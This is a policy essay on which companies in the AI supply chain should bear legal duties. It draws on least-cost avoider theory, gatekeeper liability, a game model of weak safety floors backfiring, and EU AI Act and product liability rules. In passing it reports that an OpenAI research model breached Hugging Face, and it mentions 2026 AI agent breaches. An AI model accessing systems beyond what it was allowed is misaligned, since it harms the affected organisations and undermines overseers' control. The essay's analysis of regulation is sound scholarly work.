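The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in a 1970 book that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. He concluded that the party who could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Curl and Rozenshtein call this party the "least-cost avoider" and recommend the idea as a starting point for AI.

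Suppose missing allergies in a hospital's AI-written notes cause £100,000 of harm a year. The model's developer could prevent the omissions by retraining the model for £80,000. The notes company could prevent them for £20,000 by checking each summary against the patient's record, and doctors could do it for £300,000 by rereading every transcript. If the notes company has to pay for the harm, it will spend £20,000 to avoid losing £100,000. A duty on the doctors would cost three times as much as the harm it prevented.

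The right layer depends on the type of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that developers and the companies that build products are often best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, while the user may be the right target for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, they think it may be appropriate to hold every company in the chain liable for the whole loss.

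In practice, nobody knows the figures. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine someone relying on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the product's maker could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest. Calabresi's partial answer was to put the cost on whoever could most easily bargain with the others to correct a mistake. But a small notes company can rarely bargain with a large AI developer.

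Looking for the one party that can prevent harm most cheaply can also miss the best solution. If the developer and the notes company could together prevent the omissions by spending £5,000 each, the law should encourage both to act.

### The gatekeeper

Some wrongdoers are hard to find or have no money to pay for the damage, but they need help from someone who is easier to regulate. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. An example is an accountant whose client commits fraud. The article's answer has four conditions:

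- Ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers enough.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them.
- The gatekeeper can stop them reliably, even if they look for help elsewhere.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A seller of explosive chemicals comes close to meeting all four conditions. OpenAI did not meet the third in the case of the talking teddy bear, because FoloToy's website named a new model supplier soon after OpenAI cut off the company's access. Search engines only partly meet it, because many visitors reach nudification sites without using one.

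*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes why gatekeepers often disappoint. They depend financially on the clients they are supposed to police, and they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Large deals involve several gatekeepers, whose checks can leave gaps. Lawmakers also have to show that adding gatekeeper liability to the wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Tuch thinks this depends on so many conditions that it may be impossible to establish to the satisfaction of cautious lawmakers.

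Two other scholars, Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, proposed a lighter duty based on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would report their suspicions to a regulator and receive immunity in return. Tuch supports the idea but sees a problem with the immunity. Broad immunity gives a gatekeeper less reason to keep checking once it has filed a report. But if the immunity is narrow, reporting is an extra burden and may even increase the gatekeeper's liability by showing that it had noticed warning signs.

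Tuch would also encourage gatekeepers to share information with each other, because each may know too little on its own to become suspicious. The same could be true of AI, where a cloud company sees how much computing a customer uses, a model developer sees the requests, and a payment firm sees who is paying.

### The layer where the problem arises

Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, proposed a rule for regulating the internet, which engineers had deliberately built in layers. The lower layers carry packets of data, and applications such as email and web browsers run on top. Solum and Chung argue that regulators should respect this separation by acting at the layer where a problem arises or, if they can't, by crossing as few layers as possible. *Why Can’t the English Learn How to Speak?* (2007), a blog post that criticises other parts of their argument, accepts that there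 are reasonable grounds for regulating one layer at a time instead of tinkering with one to affect another.

For example, a 2002 Pennsylvania law let officials order internet providers to block websites that showed child sexual abuse. Many providers did this by blocking the IP address of the computer that hosted a site, but unrelated sites often shared that address. In 2004 a federal court struck down the law after finding that providers had blocked more than a million innocent sites to block about 400 illegal ones.

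Restricting chips to prevent bad medical summaries would be a similar mistake. But the principle is harder to apply to AI, because AI layers are less separate than the internet's. Internet engineers hide each layer's workings from the others so that they can change one without disturbing the rest, a protection AI developers lack. Some faults, such as the one Dubiński's team found in GPT-4o, arise mainly when fine-tuning and a system prompt combine, and for these faults the principle does not identify one layer to regulate.

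*Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* (2013) gives another reason for caution. A law that organised internet regulation around the layers, as some scholars and companies wanted, could lock in the technology of its time. The EU's old telecoms rules had this weakness.

### The use and its risk chain

Wang and colleagues would usually regulate what people do with AI and the consequences, whatever technology is involved. They expect rules for a general-purpose model itself to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because its uses carry such different risks. Tests of the model alone are also limited, because they leave out the instructions, users and workplaces that help determine whether it does harm.

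They also warn that companies can switch technologies to avoid a rule. The EU's law on genetically modified crops targeted those made with recombinant DNA, a method of editing genes directly. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce the same commercially useful traits. Wang and colleagues report that these crops may carry comparable or greater risks. This resembles the boundary problem in finance, except that the producers changed their method instead of moving the business to another kind of firm.

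Wang and colleagues would still allow rules based on technical features as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, when the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits outweigh the costs. Their example is requiring image generators to have filters against fake nude pictures of real people, since the harm is well documented and the tools produce such pictures cheaply and at scale.

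For any use, they want regulators to examine the whole *risk chain*, the sequence of steps from an intention to the harm. In the case of a biological weapon, someone forms a harmful idea, turns it into genetic data, makes a live organism, grows and tests it, and finally releases it. Regulators would ask three questions about each step:

1. What makes this step difficult now, such as scarce knowledge, expensive equipment or controlled materials?
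2. Which existing rules depend on that difficulty?
3. Could AI remove it by combining steps, finding substitutes for controlled materials, or making the work faster and cheaper?

A rule may belong at a layer outside the AI industry. If an attacker needs a controlled pathogen, checks by the laboratories that supply pathogens can stop the attack even when a model has given the attacker good advice. Those checks become much less useful if AI finds a recipe that uses ordinary materials.

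The main weakness of this approach is that rules for particular uses can come too late or duplicate work. OpenAI's research model breached Hugging Face before any customer had used it. If 1,000 companies build products on the same faulty model, each may have to find and work around a fault the developer could fix once. Curl and Rozenshtein add that rules for product companies and users can shift the work to people who lack the resources or incentives to do it. Wang and colleagues accept that upstream developers should not be exempt, because these developers are few and control the core of the system.

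### How a duty on one company can make a product less safe

All four approaches can lead lawmakers to put the whole duty on one company without asking how others will respond. In Fast Company Middle East, the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer compares this to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks, knowing the restaurants will inspect the food.

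Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) turn this idea into a mathematical game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The simplest version has two players, the *maker* of a general-purpose model and a *specialist* that adapts it, such as the notes company. The maker moves first and raises the product's safety from 0 to *b*₀. The specialist then raises it to *b*₁, the safety of the finished product.

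The cost of each firm's work is the square of the improvement it makes, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the total revenue equals *b*₁. If the firms split it equally, their profits are:

Maker: ½*b*₁ − *b*₀²

Specialist: ½*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the next small improvement costs as much as it brings in. An improvement of *x* costs *x*², so each further unit costs about 2*x* and brings the specialist ½ in revenue. The specialist therefore stops at *x* = 0.25. The maker knows the specialist will add 0.25 whatever happens, so it does the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The finished product has a safety of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

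Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lets the maker invest nothing in safety and leave the specialist to fill the gap. Raising safety from 0 to 0.49 costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245. Its profit falls to 0.0049, which is still more than the zero it would earn by leaving the market. The maker loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises to 0.245. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

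The maker could not have done this without the rule. If it had invested nothing in that case, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the maker would have earned 0.125.

By the same calculation, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than having no rule. When the specialist has to meet a floor *f*, a maker that invests nothing earns *f*/2, which is more than 0.1875 when *f* is above 0.375. The specialist stays in the market as long as its revenue of *f*/2 covers its cost of *f*², which is true up to 0.5. A floor just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by almost a quarter.

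| Rule | Maker's safety, *b*₀ | Final safety, *b*₁ | Maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the maker | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the maker and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

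The two floors in the last row make the product safer and raise both firms' profits. Without a rule, each firm pays the full cost of its own improvements but gets only half the revenue from them, so both stop too early. They would earn more if each added 0.5, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. Once the maker had added 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5, but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The maker can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" here because the law makes both firms do what each would have liked to promise.

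The other rows show that a floor's level matters as well as its layer. A floor on the maker alone never lowers safety in this model, but the maker pays for the improvement while the specialist benefits. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone makes the product just as safe as the two floors together, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so a slight rise in costs would drive it out of the market. Regulating both firms doesn't guarantee a good result. With floors of 0.1 on the maker and 0.49 on the specialist, the maker would do the minimum and safety would still fall to 0.49.

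Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the firms split the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety as long as both firms receive a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the maker's share is larger. In one of their examples, the firms can renegotiate the split after learning of the floor of 0.49. The maker then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but final safety is still 0.49. They find the same harmful effect when firms also choose how well the product performs, as long as the market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance.

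### What the game leaves out

The model shows that a weak rule can backfire, but some of its assumptions make this more likely than it would be in practice. Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law or help choose between tools such as liability and audits.

The firms in the game never have to compensate anyone. A maker that might have to pay for accidents would have another reason to invest, but how strong a reason would depend on what it is liable for. If its payments depended on the safety of the finished product, cutting its investment from 0.25 to nothing might change them little, because that safety falls by only 0.01. The same cut could be expensive if the maker were liable for faults in its own model.

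The simple version also has only one maker and one specialist. If a rival maker still offered a model with a safety of 0.25, the specialist could switch and earn 0.1875 instead of 0.0049. Competition could therefore prevent the maker from cutting its investment. But when a maker supplies many fields, a cut in its investment can reduce safety in all of them. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that applying the same floor to all of them lowered safety in all three fields. They leave competition between firms for future research.

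The regulator in the game can measure safety exactly, and every firm that stays in the market complies. Suppose instead that the maker invests nothing because it expects the specialist to meet the floor of 0.49, but the specialist cheats. The specialist would add only 0.25 and earn 0.0625, almost 13 times its profit from complying. Safety would fall to 0.25, half its level without the rule. A maker that expected the specialist to cheat would have less reason to cut its own investment.

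The least realistic assumption may be that safety is a single number, which implies that the specialist can make up for anything the maker leaves out. A notes company can check summaries for missing allergies, but it may be unable to find or repair a security flaw in the model itself. The maker could then leave less of the work to the specialist. Experiments have also found that fine-tuning can accidentally make a model less safe, which the specialist in the game never does.

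Finally, the market in the game rewards safety. Customers may pay for accurate medical notes, but they have little reason to pay for protection against an attack on strangers. If firms wouldn't invest in some kind of safety without a rule, a weak rule can't reduce their investment.

### Tests for choosing a layer

The theories and the game suggest six questions for lawmakers to ask before choosing a layer. The table applies them to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and to software that screens job applicants unfairly.

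| Question | Biological weapon | Unfair screening |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change whether the harm happens? | The model's developer; suppliers of dangerous biological materials | The software vendor; the employer |
| Who can discover the risk in time? | The developer, by testing before release; a supplier, when it receives an order | The employer, from its own applicants' results; the vendor, by testing the tool |
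| Can a regulator find them and check what they do? | Usually, but rarely the attacker | Yes, if it can demand their records |
| Can people get round them? | Yes, with another model or an unchecked supplier | Yes, with another tool or a biased human recruiter |
| Might another party do less as a result? | Yes, if developers rely on suppliers' checks | Yes, if vendors leave all testing to employers |
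| What useful activity would the rule restrict? | Some vaccine and disease research | Little, if the duty is to test the software |

In the weapon case, the developer of the most capable models should have a duty to test them before release. The damage would be irreversible, so a law that applied only after someone misused the model would come too late. The attacker may also be anonymous or abroad. The hospital and the notes company can do almost nothing about this risk, so a duty on them would add cost without much protection. Entity-based regulation would cover the largest of these developers but not the small ones.

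The developer's duty would not be enough, since an attacker could use an open-weight model from another country. Suppliers of biological materials should therefore have to screen their customers. These checks work whichever model the attacker used, if the attacker still needs something the suppliers control. The stronger the checks are, the less a regulator needs to restrict what models can explain. That matters because, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, detailed knowledge of viruses can help people develop vaccines as well as weapons.

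The main duties for preventing unfair screening belong with the vendor and the employer. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model can tell the vendor about known biases, but it does not know which job an employer is filling or who has applied. It also has no single standard of fairness to build in. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Lawmakers or regulators have to choose a standard that suits hiring.

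The vendor should test the software and correct faults that affect many customers. The employer should check the results for its own applicants, because a vendor's combined figures can hide them. If only the employer has a duty, as in New York City, the vendor can leave the testing to its customers, which is the risk described in the game. A duty on the vendor alone would do little to stop an employer from using the scores unfairly.

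The regulator also has to detect violations. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research finding that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. New York City missed most of the problems that state auditors found in its hiring software cases, and larger fines would have done little to fix that. Lawsuits can't fully replace inspections, because rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them and can't see how it scored anyone else.

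## Which rule designs keep working when the risk moves?

Vendors and employers are the right parties to hold legal duties for hiring software as companies sell it today. If employers start asking a general chatbot to rank applicants instead, there may be no hiring vendor to bind. Some laws try to prepare for such changes by attaching duties to whoever makes a decision or alters a product, requiring companies to pass on information, or letting a regulator change what triggers a duty.

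### Duties that follow control

EU data protection law puts most of its duties on the *controller*. Arthur Cox's *The Perils of Plug-ins for Website Operators* defines this as the party that determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. A hospital, a shop or an AI company can be a controller for some uses of data and not for others.

The EU Court of Justice applied this definition in a case against Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When people opened the site, their browsers sent personal data to Facebook, even if they had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. A consumer group sued the shop for failing to inform visitors or get their consent. According to IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, Fashion ID replied that it had no influence over what data the browsers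 sent or what Facebook did with it.

In July 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union divided the processing into steps. According to its press release, *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019), the shop could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, because it had chosen to embed the button and gained publicity from it. Facebook alone controlled what happened to the data afterwards. The shop therefore had to tell visitors about the collection and, if it relied on their consent, get that consent only for collecting and sending the data.

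The Court was applying a directive from 1995, nine years before Facebook existed. The definition still worked because it describes a decision, and somebody has to make that decision whatever the technology. It would also work for the doctors' notes software. A notes company that chooses to send transcripts to a model developer could not avoid responsibility just because the developer's computers do the rest. If the developer then used the transcripts to train its next model for its own purposes, it would normally be the controller for that step.

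However, a company can control whether something happens without controlling how. Fashion ID could remove the button but could not change what data it sent, just as the maker of an API wrapper can change suppliers but cannot retrain the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) would allocate AI duties according to who has control, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who can prevent the harm. These grounds can point to different companies. Fashion ID, for example, benefited from the button but had little ability to alter it.

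The approach is also slow and leaves companies to work out the details. The consumer group complained in 2015, and four years later the German court still had to check the facts. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules that Facebook and website operators are joint controllers*, the ruling was likely to affect the contracts that companies need when they embed such plug-ins. A small shop has little power to negotiate those terms with Facebook.

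### Roles that change with conduct

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act lets a company's legal role change with what it does. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
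- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these tests to several hypothetical cases.

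| What a company does | Does it become a provider? |
|---|---|
| Builds a tool that sends CVs to a general-purpose AI system and returns a ranked shortlist | Yes, because the new purpose is high-risk, though nobody changed the model |
| Extends a hiring tool to promotions, with new staff data and video analysis | Probably, if the original assessment did not cover these changes |
| Retrains the hiring tool on the latest year of applications | Unclear |
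| Lets HR staff use a general assistant to compare candidates | Unclear |

A compute threshold would miss the first case. The last case is harder because the staff still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr warns that if the legal test for a change of purpose is too easy to meet, many ordinary chatbot users could become providers of high-risk systems. A strict test would let an employer avoid the duties by keeping a person nominally in charge of the ranking.

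Article 25 works less well when no single company has made the important change. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system bases its alarms partly on the first one's scores. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well because the second vendor tested them with the old scores. Yet neither vendor has made a substantial modification. An AI agent that takes on a high-risk task by itself poses a similar problem, since Article 25 depends on someone having changed the system's purpose.

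The original provider no longer counts as the provider of the changed system, but it must help the new provider. It has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing where relevant. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that does so anyway takes on a provider's duties without that help. A separate rule, with no such opt-out, requires suppliers of models and other components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and assistance they will give.

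Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. Schnurr proposes that the EU's AI Office publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance does for medical software. This would reduce the uncertainty, but examples go out of date. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind Schnurr's paper, and they would benefit from clear limits on who becomes a provider.

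### Liability that follows the product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable without fault. A victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Software, including AI, now counts as a product.

A company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's liability if the original maker did not control the change. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes an exception for damage from a part that the change did not affect. Several companies can be liable together for the same damage.

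Under the directive's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the original manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to someone else's modification, or if it can supply updates. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own platform would probably meet this definition. It is less clear whether a company that sells an open-weight model would. The company can't update copies on other people's computers, but a licence that permits modification might count as consent.

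Suppose a notes company sells an AI scribe under its own name, and a patient dies because the scribe's summary left out an allergy. The family could sue the notes company without proving negligence. If the defect was in the underlying model, they might also have a claim against the developer. They would not first have to find out which company caused the defect, provided they could prove that the finished product was defective.

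The directive does less for other kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. It contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses their AI agents cause. A job applicant also cannot bring a claim under the directive solely because hiring software discriminated against them.

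The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped some of these victims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. After the agent breaches of summer 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development too. They would then apply to harm that a model causes before it is put on the market.

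Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also defended the withdrawal. But the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

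Kokalari's argument does not resolve the question of compensation, because the AI Act gives victims no right to damages. A better reason to wait is that court decisions under the new product rules would show what is still missing. Those decisions may take a while. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

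### Information that travels both ways

A company cannot work around a fault it doesn't know about. The AI Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to give product builders up-to-date documentation on what a model can and cannot do. Teichmann compares this documentation to a model card, a standard document that lists a model's intended uses, test results and known failures. The builder of a high-risk product uses the documentation to assess risks and write instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions and keep the product's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act usually exempts developers of open-source models from providing this documentation.

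Less information has to travel in the other direction. Meyers and colleagues set out who must report a serious incident under the Act.

| Who learns of the incident | Whom they must tell | Whom the Act doesn't require them to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk product | The product's provider and the authorities | The model's developer |
| Provider of a high-risk product | The authorities, normally within 15 days | The model's developer |
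| Developer of a systemic-risk model | The AI Office and national authorities | Companies that build on the model |
| Developer of any other general-purpose model | Nobody | Authorities, builders and deployers |

Imagine ten companies build medical products on one model, and the model starts to underrate the danger of chest pain. The first company to discover this must tell the authorities, but it doesn't have to tell the developer, who could fix the fault for everyone. If the developer finds out some other way, it doesn't have to warn the other nine companies. Officials may pass the warning on, but that takes time and depends on whether they realise the products share a model.

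Food law has a better system. As Williams and colleagues describe it, EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and whom they sold it to, "one step back – one step forward". If an ingredient turns out to be contaminated, regulators can trace it to its source and to every product that contains it, even though no company has to know the whole chain. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators might similarly require those who modify AI models to record which model they started from and what they changed.

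CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) starts from a practical problem and reaches a similar solution. A company selling a high-risk product may be unable to identify every supplier, let alone sign a contract with each one. CERRE, which also published Schnurr's paper, proposes passing information through companies that already have contracts with each other. Some of this information would be public and some confidential, and only regulators would see the most sensitive material.

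A reporting duty depends less than most designs on guessing the right layer, because each company only has to know its neighbours. Meyers and colleagues would still make one company mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work, but would have everyone share information afterwards. The duty is weakest when a company has no neighbour to tell. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer beyond a licence, and the developer may have no list of users to warn. Recipients also need a reason to act on the information, so a reporting duty works best alongside liability.

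### Triggers that a regulator can update

The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold for models with systemic risk as technology changes. By April 2026 the Commission had not used this power, so there was no track record to show how quickly it would update the figure.

American export controls have a longer record with thresholds for computing power. In the 1990s the government required licences to export computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia. As ordinary computers caught up, the government repeatedly raised the limit. In January 2001 it announced an increase from 28,000 to 85,000 million theoretical operations per second, and a year later it announced another, to 190,000. It had to notify Congress of an increase and allow time for review, at first 180 days. In 2006 the Commerce Department also replaced the unit of measurement. But none of the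 new limits dealt with buyers who linked several permitted machines to get the power of a restricted one.

Updating a rule can do more if it changes what the regulator measures. In October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon began selling China a version of its A100 with slower connections. A year later the department dropped the test for connection speed, which brought the new chip under the rules.

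In these cases, agencies did use such powers, sometimes several times, but the industry had already moved before each change. An agency that can only change a number also cannot move a trigger to another layer. A higher EU compute threshold, for example, would still leave out small reasoning models. A power to add new criteria would help more, but it would let an agency extend duties to companies that the legislature never discussed, which is why lawmakers often want notice or a veto.

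### Approval of modifications

Aviation regulators check changes before anyone uses them. In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a *type certificate* showing that it meets safety rules. A company that wants to make a major change to someone else's certified design needs a *supplemental type certificate*. Williams and colleagues give the example of winglets, small upturned tips that a company might add to an aircraft's wings to save fuel. The company must test how they affect the whole aircraft, because a part that is sound by itself may still make the plane unstable.

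The burden depends on the size of the effect. Minor changes, which do not appreciably alter things like weight, balance or strength, need much less scrutiny, while a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. Similarly, medicines regulators in the EU and UK let a manufacturer make a minor change to an approved drug by notifying them, but require permission before a major one.

For AI, this approach has the advantage that a regulator would examine the modified model in its product, together with the system prompt and tools, instead of asking which company was at fault. But AI changes are difficult to sort into minor and major ones in advance. An engineer can calculate what a winglet weighs and how it affects lift. The effects of small changes to GPT-4o and Grok were much harder to foresee, so a regulator might have to test a change thoroughly before deciding whether it was minor.

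Aviation also starts from a design that a regulator has already approved, while most general-purpose AI systems have no approved version to compare changes against. Far more people and companies modify AI systems than aircraft, and a company may edit its system prompt several times a week. Requiring approval would be easier to justify for a few dangerous changes, such as removing the safety training from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

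Even aviation's system can fail, because the regulator relies on the applicant to describe a change accurately. The US regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as a modified version of an older aircraft. During development, Boeing had made a new flight control system much more powerful than its early safety analysis assumed, and some of the officials certifying the aircraft did not know. The flight control system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing was changing its own design, so this was not a supplemental certificate, but regulators rely on applicants in the same way for those.

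### The cost of a rule that moves

Companies often object that a rule covering several layers makes them repeat each other's work. A partial remedy is to limit a company's duties to what it changed, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes for modified general-purpose models. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, a company that substantially modifies a product is responsible for the affected part. Its duties extend further if the change affects the security of the whole product, according to Better Regulation's *Article 22 Other cases in which obligations of manufacturers apply* (2024).

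Article 25 of the AI Act is more demanding, because a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Under general EU guidance on product rules, companies need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect, but the modifier needs the earlier test results to skip those tests. An original provider that has forbidden high-risk uses does not have to hand over the results, so the modifier may have to repeat the tests anyway.

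Small firms may become manufacturers without noticing. Januschewsky runs a small communications business in Austria, builds software with an AI coding tool and was about to test a first app with other users. Januschewsky expects the new liability rules to matter more to such firms than the AI Act. They can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update while they still control the software.

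Exempting these firms would leave injured people to pay for the firms' mistakes. The directive offers narrower relief by letting a larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product waive by contract its right to reclaim compensation from that firm. The victim can still sue the larger company. A small firm that sells directly to the public gets no such relief and may need insurance before it earns anything.

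Extending an old rule can also have unintended effects, as when the EU's wider telecoms definition disrupted the search for child abuse images. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by checking which other laws use a term before they redefine it. The new Product Liability Directive is a more careful extension. It adds software to the definition of a product, but it also includes rules for updates, lost data and changes made after sale, which the 1985 directive had not needed for simpler goods such as kettles.
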